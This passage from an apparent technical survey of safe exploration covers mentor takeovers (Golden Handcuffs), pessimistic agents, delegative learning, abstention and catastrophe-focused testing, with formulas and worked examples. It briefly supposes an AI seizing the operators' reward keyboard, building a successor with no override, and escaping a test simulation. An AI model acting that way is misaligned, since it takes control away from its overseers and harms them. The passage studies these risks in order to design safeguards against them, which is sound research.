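If the learner also has a familiar arm that pays $v$ in every round, it avoids the new arm whenever $q$ is above $(1-v)/(L+1)$. With $L$ at 999, this limit is 0.0005 if the familiar arm pays 0.5, and 0.0001 if it pays 0.9. The limit falls as $v$ rises because a learner that already earns high rewards has less to gain from trying something new and still risks the large penalty.

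With an ordinary penalty, a Bayes-optimal learner accepts more risk when the possible gain is larger or lasts longer. Here the gain can't exceed 1 per round, and the imaginary loss lasts as long as the gain would. The discount factor does not appear in the limit.

On its own, this learner might never try the new arm. If a mentor pulls the new arm and nothing bad happens, that refutes the hypothesis that the first pull is disastrous. The learner will still have hypotheses under which the second or the tenth pull is disastrous, but these take longer to describe and have less weight.

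The mentors therefore do the exploring, so the learner doesn't have to try everything until something destroys it. In round $t$, a random takeover starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ rounds. The mentors' share of the rounds slowly shrinks towards zero. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, after a million rounds a takeover has a 1 percent chance of starting in each round and lasts about 230 rounds, so the mentors still act most of the time. After $10^{12}$ rounds, their share is between 4 and 5 percent.

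### Moments that are easy to describe

In the general version, the prior determines the disaster's probability, which someone had to choose in the example. A hypothesis is any program that reads the learner's actions and produces observations and rewards, and a program of $\ell$ bits has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. This is the prior of AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, except that −L is also a possible reward.

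Some of these programs behave like an ordinary world up to a certain moment and then give a reward of −L forever. Their weight depends on how easy that moment is to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen measure this with stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the actions, observations and rewards as they happen and stops exactly at the history's end.

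A history that ends the first time anyone pulls the third arm has a low stopping complexity, because "stop the first time anyone pulls the third arm" is a short program. This is true even if the history contains a million random rewards that would take a million bits to write down. If nothing distinctive has just happened, the program may have to count rounds, and the number in "stop after round 738,912" alone needs about 20 bits.

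The safety theorem uses a closely related quantity, the stopping probability $M(h)$, which is the probability that a program made of random bits stops exactly at the end of history $h$. If the stopping complexity is $k$ bits, the stopping probability is at least $2^{-k}$. A program can stop only once along a history, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in that history add up to at most 1. For example, at most a hundred moments in the agent's life can have a stopping probability of 0.01 or more.

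A moment can be easy to describe without being new in any way that matters. "Stop after round 1,000,000" is also a short program, so if L is large enough, the mentor takes over in that round regardless of what is happening. The same applies to the first few rounds.

### Why a mentor has to go first

The safety proof builds the imaginary disasters from parts already in the prior. A fixed instruction of $c$ bits can join any program that has predicted the history correctly so far with any second program that stops exactly at the present moment. In the resulting hypothesis, the world follows the first program until the second one stops, and every reward from then on is −L.

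The new hypothesis has so far made the same predictions as the ordinary one it copies, so no observation can have favoured either. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gave nearly all the weight to the same kind of punishing copy. Here the copies have very little weight, but L is large enough to compensate.

Adding up all such pairs of programs shows that the learner must give a probability of at least $2^{-c}M(h)$ to receiving −L from now on. Putting this in place of $q$ in the earlier formula gives

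$$V \le 1-(L+1)\,2^{-c}M(h),$$

where $V$ is the value of the learner's best plan. This is −1 or less whenever $M(h)$ is at least $2^{c+1}/(L+1)$, and a mentor then acts.

The last step applies the same argument to the history with the learner's next action added. If that action would cause an event that is easy to describe and has never happened, the value after taking it is −1 or less. But the learner acts only when its best plan is worth more than −1, so it never picks that action.

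For example, if $c$ is 3 bits and L is 999, the mentor must take over at any moment that a program of 5 bits or fewer can pick out. In any real programming language, the instruction would be much longer than 3 bits, and L would have to be larger to match.

From this Ebtekar and Cohen derive the guarantee that matters in practice. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognize in the history, and let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. There is a constant $C$, the same for all events, such that if

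$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the learner never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. If the mentors themselves have short descriptions, one such event is "an action that no mentor would ever take", so a large enough L rules out all such actions.

The guarantee holds for every history, without any error probability, and the proof does not assume that any of the hypotheses is true. The designer only has to specify an upper limit on the length of $E$'s description, not $E$ itself.

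A single precedent can end the protection, however. The general result is that the learner can cause the event as its $n$-th occurrence only if

$$n\log^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If L is at its minimum, the right-hand side is 1, and the inequality holds for $n = 2$. If L is a thousand times larger, the inequality first holds at $n = 37$, so the mentors must have caused the event 36 times before the learner can cause it.

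The required L also doubles with every additional bit of $K(E)+C$, reaching about $10^{30}$ at 100 bits. A program that could recognize "a patient has suffered a serious side effect" from raw observations would be far longer than 100 bits.

### What the protection costs

A larger L makes the mentor take over at smaller probabilities of disaster, and therefore more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of rounds in which the predicted value is −1 or less is at most

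$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. This limit covers the agent's entire life, however long it is.

The bound holds because the learner updates on its failed predictions. No reward is below $-L$, so a value of $-1$ or less requires a probability of at least $1/L$ for negative rewards, averaged over future rounds with the discount weights. These rewards never arrive, so the hypotheses that predicted them lose weight and the true hypothesis gains it. The true hypothesis's weight starts at $w$ and can't exceed 1, so the probabilities that the learner gives to a negative reward in the next round, summed over all rounds, come to at most $\ln(1/w)$ in expectation. For a reward $s$ rounds ahead, the total is at most $s$ times that. Averaging over $s$ with the discount weights gives $\ln(1/w)/(1-\gamma)$. Each safety takeover adds at least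 $1/L$ to this total, so the expected number of takeovers is at most $L\ln(1/w)/(1-\gamma)$.

In the table, the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and the discount factor is 0.99. The third column gives the length in bits of the longest description of a disaster that is sure to trigger the mentor, including the $c$ bits of the joining instruction.

| L | Probability of disaster at which the mentor takes over | Longest description covered | Limit on expected safety takeovers |
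|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2 | 2 bits | 62,000 rounds |
| 999 | 0.002 | 8 bits | 6.9 million rounds |
| 999,999 | 0.000002 | 18 bits | 6.9 billion rounds |

The capability theorem compares the agent with its mentors. Let $\Delta_t$ be how much more the best mentor would earn than the agent from round $t$ onwards, or 0 if the agent does at least as well. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^2\right] = O\big(T^{2/3}\log T\big),$$

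so the average squared shortfall per round shrinks to zero. As with asymptotic optimality, rewards that an earlier mistake has put out of reach do not count as a shortfall.

The theorem gives a rate as well as a limit, but the constants are enormous. The main terms of the bound grow with the square of L. Since $\Delta_t$ can't exceed 1, the sum can't exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only once it is below $T$. With one mentor, L at 999 and the other numbers as in the table, this takes about $2\times10^{25}$ rounds. The agent may well catch up with its mentor much sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

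### Taking the worst case instead of the average

An earlier design gets a similar result without any negative reward. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and takes the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It values each plan by its worst result under any of these hypotheses, then follows the plan whose worst result is best. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ 95 percent pessimistic.

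To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling. It asks when the mentor's value under this draw exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random amount. If the mentor's value is 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.3 and the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 25 percent. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is 0.

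Here, a reward of 0 serves as −L. True rewards are always above 0, but the prior includes copies of the true world in which every reward is 0 once the event $E$ has happened. Until then, the ratio of such a copy's weight to the true hypothesis's weight stays constant. As in the proof for the plausible-set guardrail, the true hypothesis's weight rarely falls far below its prior value. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the hypotheses the agent uses to find the worst case, and any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst case of 0. The agent will choose another plan, or ask the mentor if every plan has a worst case of 0.

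If $w_E$ is the prior weight of the copy, the probability that the agent ever causes $E$ before it has happened is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

With $w_E$ at 0.001, keeping this below 1 percent requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world and its copies gain weight before the agent takes over.

The two designs treat small probabilities differently. Suppose one ordinary hypothesis has a weight of 0.992, and 800 disaster hypotheses share the other 0.008 equally. A learner with $\beta$ at 0.99 ignores all 800, while Golden Handcuffs with L at 999 adds up their weights and gets a value of at most −7. If instead a single disaster hypothesis has a weight of 0.0001, a learner with $\beta$ at 0.99999 treats that hypothesis as if it were certain, while the Golden Handcuffs value falls by only 0.1.

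Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero, but they give no rates for either result. Their safety result covers events that a computer can check within a chosen limit on time and memory, whereas Golden Handcuffs covers any event that a program can recognize but uses a prior that no computer can calculate.

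A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. Both actions are familiar, and for any $\beta$, the agent eventually chooses heads in clearly more than half of the rounds.

The same example reveals a gap in the idea of precedent. Let $E$ be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99 percent sure that the choices are biased towards heads. $E$ is certain to happen eventually, but if $\beta$ is close to 1 and the observer's calculation is simple enough, the agent is very unlikely to trigger it. So in most runs, the agent makes nearly all the choices, but the mentor makes the last one before the observer is convinced. Under the guarantee, a harmful event reached this way would count as the mentor's doing. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a related concern about their own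 design, in which each mentor takes over whatever situation earlier policies have left behind.

Cohen and Hutter's other example is an AI system whose operators enter its reward at a keyboard. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another is that it depends on which keys someone presses. Suppose ordinary work is worth 0.7 under both hypotheses, and seizing the keyboard is worth 0.1 under the first and 1 under the second. If a learner gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and maximises its average reward, it values seizing the keyboard at 0.73 and does so. A learner that takes the worst case compares 0.1 with 0.7 and keeps working. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and say that it needs more rigour.

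In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen notes that the theorem concerns actions that cause an event immediately. Taking an action that will probably cause the event later is itself an event, so the theorem can cover that too, but recognizing such an action may take more computation than the chosen limit allows. He also accepts that an agent with a safe $\beta$ might never become much better than a human. One reader observed that this agent would not take extreme action even in an extreme situation.

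### Problems that remain

Golden Handcuffs blocks good novelty as well as bad. An L large enough to stop the learner from causing a hospital's first death from a drug interaction will also stop it from achieving the first cure of some disease, if the cure is as easy to recognize. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this can block any result that the mentors are not skilled enough to achieve. More capable or more adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe. The safety guarantee is only as strong as the mentors' own restraint, because a harmful event that a mentor causes becomes a precedent.

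The learner might also build a successor that has no override. A mentor can take over from the original learner to redirect it or shut it down, but may have no power over the successor. Building such a successor would be unprecedented, so the guarantee could prevent it, but only if the event has a short enough description for the chosen L.

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its prior is not computable. Any working version would need an approximation, and Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines what that does to the guarantees. In his analysis a model learns to predict from training episodes. Its training error $\eta$ is the number of bits per episode by which its predictions are worse than the ideal ones. A second number, $\kappa$, is the largest factor by which the learner reaches any situation more often than the training policy did.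 The extra prediction error in an environment with a shortest description of $K$ bits can then be of order

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K}.$$

With $\eta = 0.001$, $\kappa = 10$ and $K = 20$, this is about 10,000. Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments reach this order, and that requiring a computable model does not avoid it.

The override is especially sensitive to such errors because it depends on small probabilities. In the first example, the mentor took over when the probability of disaster was 0.002. Suppose an approximate model puts it at 0.0001, so the highest possible value of the arm rises from −1 to 0.9 and the mentor no longer takes over. This mistake adds only about 0.006 bits to the training error for each episode in which someone pulls the arm. If that happens in one episode out of a hundred, the average is 0.00006 bits, and if it never happens, the training error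 doesn't reflect the mistake. The agent can therefore fail to call the mentor even when its model looks almost perfect in training.

A designer can compensate by having the agent hand over control at a higher predicted value. For games of fixed length, Suwandi derives a threshold with which the approximate agent always hands over control when the ideal agent would, though it may also call the mentor when the ideal agent would not. He also gives a counterexample showing that the approximate agent may not avoid the harmful event even if it agrees with the ideal agent about when to hand over control.

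In his post, Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that searches for a simple hypothesis that fits past observations but makes the learner's plan look bad. He doubts that any such shortcut is sure to preserve the safety results.

Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They say tests are needed to show whether any value of L is both safe enough and permissive enough for real tasks, and that theory is still needed to judge whether good results would carry over to other situations.

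## Safe sources of information: abstaining, asking and testing beforehand

The Heaven or Hell problem, in which a learner can't tell an unboundedly good arm from an unboundedly bad one, can also arise when rewards are bounded. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 in every round, but taking action $b$ even once leaves the learner with a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the actions swap roles. If the learner begins with $a$ with probability $s$ and otherwise with $b$, its first action traps it at 0 with probability $1-s$ in the first environment and $s$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, and the learner's regret in that environment is linear.

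A prior can't remove this loss. A learner that gives the first environment a probability of 0.9 will choose $a$, which is right under its beliefs, and will be ruined whenever the second environment is real. It can't correct its beliefs by experiment, because it can't undo the first experiment.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) group the usual approaches to safe learning by what they assume: that the learner can recover from every error, that it knows enough in advance (for instance, a safe baseline arm), or that it can get help. A learner can also stay close to situations it already handles well, or make its mistakes in a simulation first. Of the methods below, only Kosoy's uses a posterior.

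### Abstaining far from familiar cases

In each round of Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner observes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers such as a patient's age and blood pressure. It then either commits, which means following a policy it already has, or abstains and gets a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of $r(x)$, which is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The learner sees a noisy version of this reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

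Two assumptions make learning possible. The policy does some good in the most familiar situation, so $r(0) > 0$, and similar inputs give similar rewards:

$$|r(x)-r(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Together they imply that $r(x)$ is above $-L\|x\|$. If $L$ is 1, the learner can't lose more than 3 by committing when a patient is 3 units from the typical patient, but it can't rule out a loss of almost 1,000 when the patient is 1,000 units away.

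The proof that careless exploration can have infinite expected regret takes one line. Let $r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$, which satisfies both assumptions. A learner that always commits in the first round has an expected regret of at least

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L\|x\| - 1\big] = L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\| - 1,$$

which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability below 1.

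The second impossibility result concerns a game of $T$ rounds in which every input is far away, at distance $T$. A coin flip decides whether committing always gives a reward of 1 or always gives $1 - LT$. A learner that never commits misses a reward of 1 per round in the good case, so its average loss over the coin flip is $T/2$. A learner that ever commits must do so the first time without evidence. In the bad case that loses $LT - 1$, for an average of $(LT-1)/2$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1000$, the two averages are 500 and 499.5. Expected regret therefore grows linearly in $T$ whatever the learner does. As in Heaven or Hell, one trial can lose about as much as the learner could gain in the whole game.

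Between these two results there is room for an algorithm. Liaw and Plaut draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the most familiar input, and the learner always abstains outside it. They divide the ball into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$. In each bin, the learner commits until

$$\hat\mu + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the bin's average observed reward, $\gamma$ is the statistical uncertainty in that average, and the last term allows for differences within the bin. From then on, it abstains in that bin for good.

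For example, with one feature, a million rounds, $L = 1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the trusted region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,800 bins. If committing loses 2 on average in some bin, the learner needs at most about 114 commits to establish that it is harmful, for a total loss of about 228. That loss is small over a million rounds, but if each round is a different patient, more than a hundred people have been harmed before the algorithm stops.

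So the algorithm restricts exploration only by distance. Inside the ball, it treats every bin as worth trying until the evidence shows otherwise, much like the optimistic algorithm of Chen and colleagues. The radius also grows with the horizon. The learner won't try an input at distance 20 in a game of a million rounds, but it will in a game of more than about 485 million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable at every horizon, and they suggest traps as a better way to model such errors.

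Divided by the number of rounds, their bound on expected regret is of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}} + \Pr\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the ball, and the second covers the gains the learner may miss outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms shrink to zero as $T$ grows. If the single feature follows a standard Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values and has an infinite average distance, 4.6 percent of inputs fall outside the ball in a game of a million rounds. With a normal distribution, almost none do.

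The first term is informative only in very long games. With one feature and all constants set to 1, it is 1.9 per round after a million rounds, which is more than the largest possible reward, and 0.08 per round after $10^{12}$ rounds. With ten features, it doesn't fall below 1 per round until about $10^{390}$ rounds.

The learner may still do well much sooner. In simulations of 500,000 rounds, Liaw and Plaut compared their algorithm with a learner that always commits, one that always abstains, and a standard optimistic algorithm. They report that the optimistic algorithm failed on Cauchy inputs, while their algorithm kept regret down by abstaining on the extreme inputs.

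The method needs $L$, the noise level and an option that is always safe, the first two in advance. A hospital can usually fall back on standard treatment, but doing nothing isn't a safe option for a self-driving car in traffic.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

If a mentor is available, the learner doesn't have to give up on unfamiliar cases. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that there has been none so far. The probability of surviving all $T$ rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's:

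$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy.

The goal is for this total to shrink to zero as the horizon grows, which is far stricter than sublinear regret. A learner that survives each round with probability 0.999 has an average loss of only 0.001 per round but a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe within a thousand rounds. The number of questions should also be sublinear, so that the learner gradually stops needing the mentor.

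The learner sees only what the mentor would do, never the payoffs, because nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. To apply the mentor's answer to other inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for input $x'$ on input $x$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\|x-x'\|$, compared with using the mentor's action for $x$.

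How well this assumption holds depends on how the inputs are described. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that gives only the size breaks the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart.

Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner that asks a sublinear number of questions can have regret close to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections and independently choose which action is safe in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges and most dangerous in the middle.

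Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of them. A wrong guess causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 40,000 on average and never more than 1 in 20,000. But over 450,000 wrong guesses, the probability of survival falls to about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

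The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. If the mentor treats every patient whose reading is above some cutoff, a few answers show roughly where the cutoff is. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a class of policies can assign actions in every possible combination. For cutoff rules it is 1, because no cutoff rule treats the patient with the lower of two readings but not the patient with the higher one. The proof requires a finite VC dimension and inputs that don't cluster too tightly. If the inputs can come in any order, it requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite for cutoff rules.

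The algorithm combines two rules. Under the first, it keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This resembles Bayes' rule, but the weight falls by a fixed factor that does not depend on how probable the answer was under each policy. Under the second, the learner asks before taking the action that the weighted policies suggest, unless the mentor has already chosen that action for an input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one.

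The first rule limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the second limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. If the expected number of disagreements is $M$, the total added probability of catastrophe is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,M .$$

With $L$ at 0.1, $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and 300 disagreements, this is 3 percent. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the learner safer, but the learner then has to ask more questions to have an answer near every input. With a spacing of 0.001, covering one feature that ranges from 0 to 1 takes a thousand answers, and covering ten such features would take $10^{30}$.

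### When a mistake changes the situation

In the 2024 model, the learner's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to a learner that must also earn rewards, in a world where some actions lead to situations it can never leave. They compare the learner with the mentor on separate runs from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret is $T-1$, although it would still be a success by the standard of asymptotic optimality.

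To bound this regret, they split it into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor does and the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in those situations.

The earlier safety result covers both parts because the learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including those chosen to represent the probability of moving from one situation to another. If the learner's total safety regret is at most $R$ for all such functions, its situations can't differ much from the mentor's, and its regret in rewards is at most $(T+1)R$. If $R$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, this bound grows more slowly than $T$.

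In the later paper, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question, the added risk of catastrophe and the average regret per round all scale as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Features $n$ | Factor after a million rounds | Rounds until it falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

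So with ten features, the theorem permits the learner to ask in about half of the first million rounds. Plaut and colleagues attribute this partly to the learner starting with no data, and expect that records of past cases would considerably reduce the number of questions.

A more serious difficulty is that the learner has to measure perfectly how similar two inputs are, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built one, and without it the learner won't ask about a dangerous case that looks familiar. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a learner that copies a careless doctor can be nearly as careless and still have low regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody should build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

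### Delegation with a posterior

Kosoy's Bayesian learner can do better than its mentor, and it doesn't need a measure of similarity. It starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, chooses them. In each round, the learner either acts or delegates to the advisor. When it delegates, it sees the advisor's action and the result.

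The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state it takes some optimal action with a probability above $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, an advisor can take suboptimal actions in nearly nine rounds out of ten and still qualify, as long as none of them destroys long-term value.

The learner can infer which actions are safe from the advisor's behavior, because an action that the advisor has any chance of taking in a given state can't lead to a trap. The learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses and delegates to the advisor if at least one of them implies that the advisor would never take that action.

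This resolves Kosoy's version of Heaven or Hell with one delegation. Suppose the learner draws the first hypothesis and would take $a$. Under the second hypothesis, $a$ is a trap that a sane advisor would never take, so the learner delegates. If the advisor takes $b$, the first hypothesis must be false, because $b$ would be a trap under it. The learner then knows which environment it is in without trying either action itself.

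In larger problems, an unlikely hypothesis could make the learner delegate for a very long time. The learner therefore drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$, which is similar to the role of $\alpha$ in the plausible set of Bengio and colleagues. Both methods carry the same kind of risk. Here, the learner may drop the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most $\eta(N-1)$.

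The number of delegations has a limit because each one is informative. The learner delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree enough about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's action always favours some of them over others. Kosoy proves that the expected information from each delegation is at least

$$\eta\,\ln\!\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{\frac{1}{\epsilon}-1}\right).$$

The learner starts with $\ln N$ of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most $\ln N$ divided by this amount. With 100 hypotheses, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the bound is about 121,000 delegations, and the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most 9.9 percent. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.0001 brings that chance below 1 percent but raises the bound to 1.2 million.

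Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink as the learner plans further ahead, that is, as its discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. Average regret per round is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1-\gamma$ is $10^{-8}$, which means planning about 100 million rounds ahead, these terms are 0.01 and 100. Both must also be multiplied by factors that depend on the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, five actions, $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the regret bound is below 1 only for horizons of more than about $7\times10^{13}$ rounds.

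The regret here is relative to the best possible policy, whereas Plaut and co-authors compare the learner only with its mentor. Delegating in every round therefore isn't enough to guarantee low regret. In an ordinary bandit where every arm is safe, even an advisor that picks arms at random is sane, and a learner that always delegated to it would incur constant regret per round.

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference because it needs a prior that contains the truth, or something close to it, and a posterior that the learner can compute. A finite list of hypotheses can meet both conditions but is unrealistic for most applications. Kosoy's proof also assumes a finite number of states, so the learner can meet the same state repeatedly, whereas a doctor never sees exactly the same patient twice. The approach of Plaut and colleagues can handle new inputs, but only because it assumes a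 measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues also say it would be premature to abandon the Bayesian approach. The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter and the Golden Handcuffs agent are also Bayesian, and they too leave exploration to mentors.

### Testing on the cases most likely to go wrong

A learner can also try dangerous arms where they do no damage, either in a simulation or with a reviewer who blocks the action. If catastrophes are rare, finding them this way takes many tests. A policy that kills one patient in 10,000 will usually cause no deaths in a thousand random tests. Jessica Taylor proposed finding such policies sooner by testing them mainly on the cases where a catastrophe seems most likely.

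In this version, each arm is a policy that responds to many different cases. The learner tries the arms in a test phase and then has to choose one for real use. If $R$ is the ordinary reward and $C$ is the probability of a catastrophe, an arm's payoff in one case is

$$R - \frac{C}{\tau},$$

where $R$ is between 0 and $b$, and $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. With $b$ at 1 and $\tau$ at 0.0001, one catastrophe cancels 10,000 units of reward.

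The number of tests that a standard algorithm needs grows with the square of the range of payoffs. Here the range is $b + 1/\tau$, or 10,001, and its square is about 100 million. With ten arms, an acceptable shortfall of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of error, the algorithm needs about $3\times10^{11}$ tests, up to a constant factor.

Taylor's method uses two draws for each test. One case comes from the distribution $p$ that the learner will meet in real use, and the learner records the reward. The other comes from a guess $\hat q$ about where this arm's catastrophes are, and the learner records a penalty of

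$$\min\left(a(b+\varepsilon),\ \frac{p(x)}{\hat q(x)}\cdot\frac{C(x)}{\tau}\right).$$

The ratio $p/\hat q$ corrects for the tests containing far more dangerous cases than real use will. The first term caps the penalty, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall and $a$ is the factor by which the guess may be wrong.

Suppose a policy kills only patients with a rare gene variant, which 1 in 10,000 patients have. Its true expected penalty is $0.0001 \times 10{,}000$, or 1. If the guess gives these patients a tenth of the tests, each of those tests adds a penalty of $0.001 \times 10{,}000$, or 10. The average is still 1, but the learner now encounters the problem in about one test in ten instead of one in 10,000.

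With $a = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cap is 11, so payoffs range from −11 to 1. The square of that range's width is 144 instead of 100 million, and the same formula gives about 430,000 tests.

The learner can still identify an unacceptable arm despite the cap if the guess is good enough. Suppose the variant occurs in 1 patient in 1,000, so the true expected penalty is 10. Each test on a patient with the variant would add a penalty of 100, but the cap reduces this to 11, and the average penalty is 1.1. Since no reward is above 1, the arm's measured payoff is at most −0.1. An arm that never causes a catastrophe scores at least 0, so the learner will prefer it. The method assumes that at least one such arm exists.

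The guess has to meet one condition for every arm and every case. Let $q(x)$ be the true share of an arm's catastrophes that occur in case $x$. Then

$$\hat q(x) \ge \frac{q(x)}{a}.$$

With $a$ at 10, the guess can put 90 percent of its tests on harmless cases, but it can't give too few to a dangerous one. If it gives patients with the 1-in-10,000 variant only a thousandth of the tests, the capped penalty averages 0.011 instead of 1. A policy with a reward of 0.9 then appears to be worth 0.889, although its true value is −0.1. The designer also needs to know $p$, the mix of cases in real use, and has to contain the tests, because if a system can escape its simulation, a failure during testing is as bad as one afterwards.

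One critic of the method proposed a simpler alternative, in which the learner tests each arm repeatedly on draws from $\hat q$ and rejects it after the first catastrophe. If a given arm either always or never causes a catastrophe on a given draw, a dangerous arm fails each test with a probability of at least $1/a$. If $a$ is 10, then 29 tests catch it with 95 percent confidence. The number of tests is roughly proportional to $a$, whereas the number Taylor's method needs grows with $a^2$. The reply was that the methods have different goals, since the simple test rejects any arm that can ever cause a catastrophe, while Taylor's method weighs the risk against the reward and so can accept a very useful arm whose risk is one in a billion.

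The critic also pointed out that $q$ is a posterior, the distribution of cases given that a catastrophe has happened. The algorithm isn't Bayesian, but a Bayesian learner with several hypotheses about what goes wrong could use them to build the guess. Both the simple test and Taylor's would still depend on including the right cases.

A later version drops the separate test phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in each round. The learner picks an arm and then decides at random whether to use it or send the decision for review. Under review, it sees the arm's reward and risk but earns nothing. In real use, it earns the payoff without seeing it. Ideally, the probability of review would be

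$$\min\left(\frac{C}{z\tau},\,1\right),$$

where $z$ is the cap on the penalty. With $\tau$ at 0.0001 and $z$ at 10, an arm with a risk of 0.0005 would go to review half the time, and one with a risk of 0.001 or more always would. An arm risky enough to reach the cap therefore never acts in the real world.

The learner doesn't know $C$, so someone has to supply estimates of these review probabilities. The estimates must never be too low, and their total must not exceed the ideal total by more than a constant factor. If some arm is always safe, both the regret and the number of reviews then grow like $T^{5/6}$, whatever the risk tolerance. However, the proof is loose, and with ten arms and 95 percent confidence, the regret bound is uninformative until about 80 million rounds, even with perfect estimates.

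## Harm that does not fit on one scale

Most of the guarantees so far concern a single number for each arm, such as an expected payoff, a mean risk or a probability of harm. But a drug can cure a patient while also causing nausea, damaging the liver and costing money. Someone has to decide how to compare these combinations of outcomes before a learner can look for the best arm.

Suppose four drugs have these rates of cure and injury.

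| Drug | Patients cured | Patients injured |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 2% |
| C | 45% | 3% |
| D | 20% | 1% |

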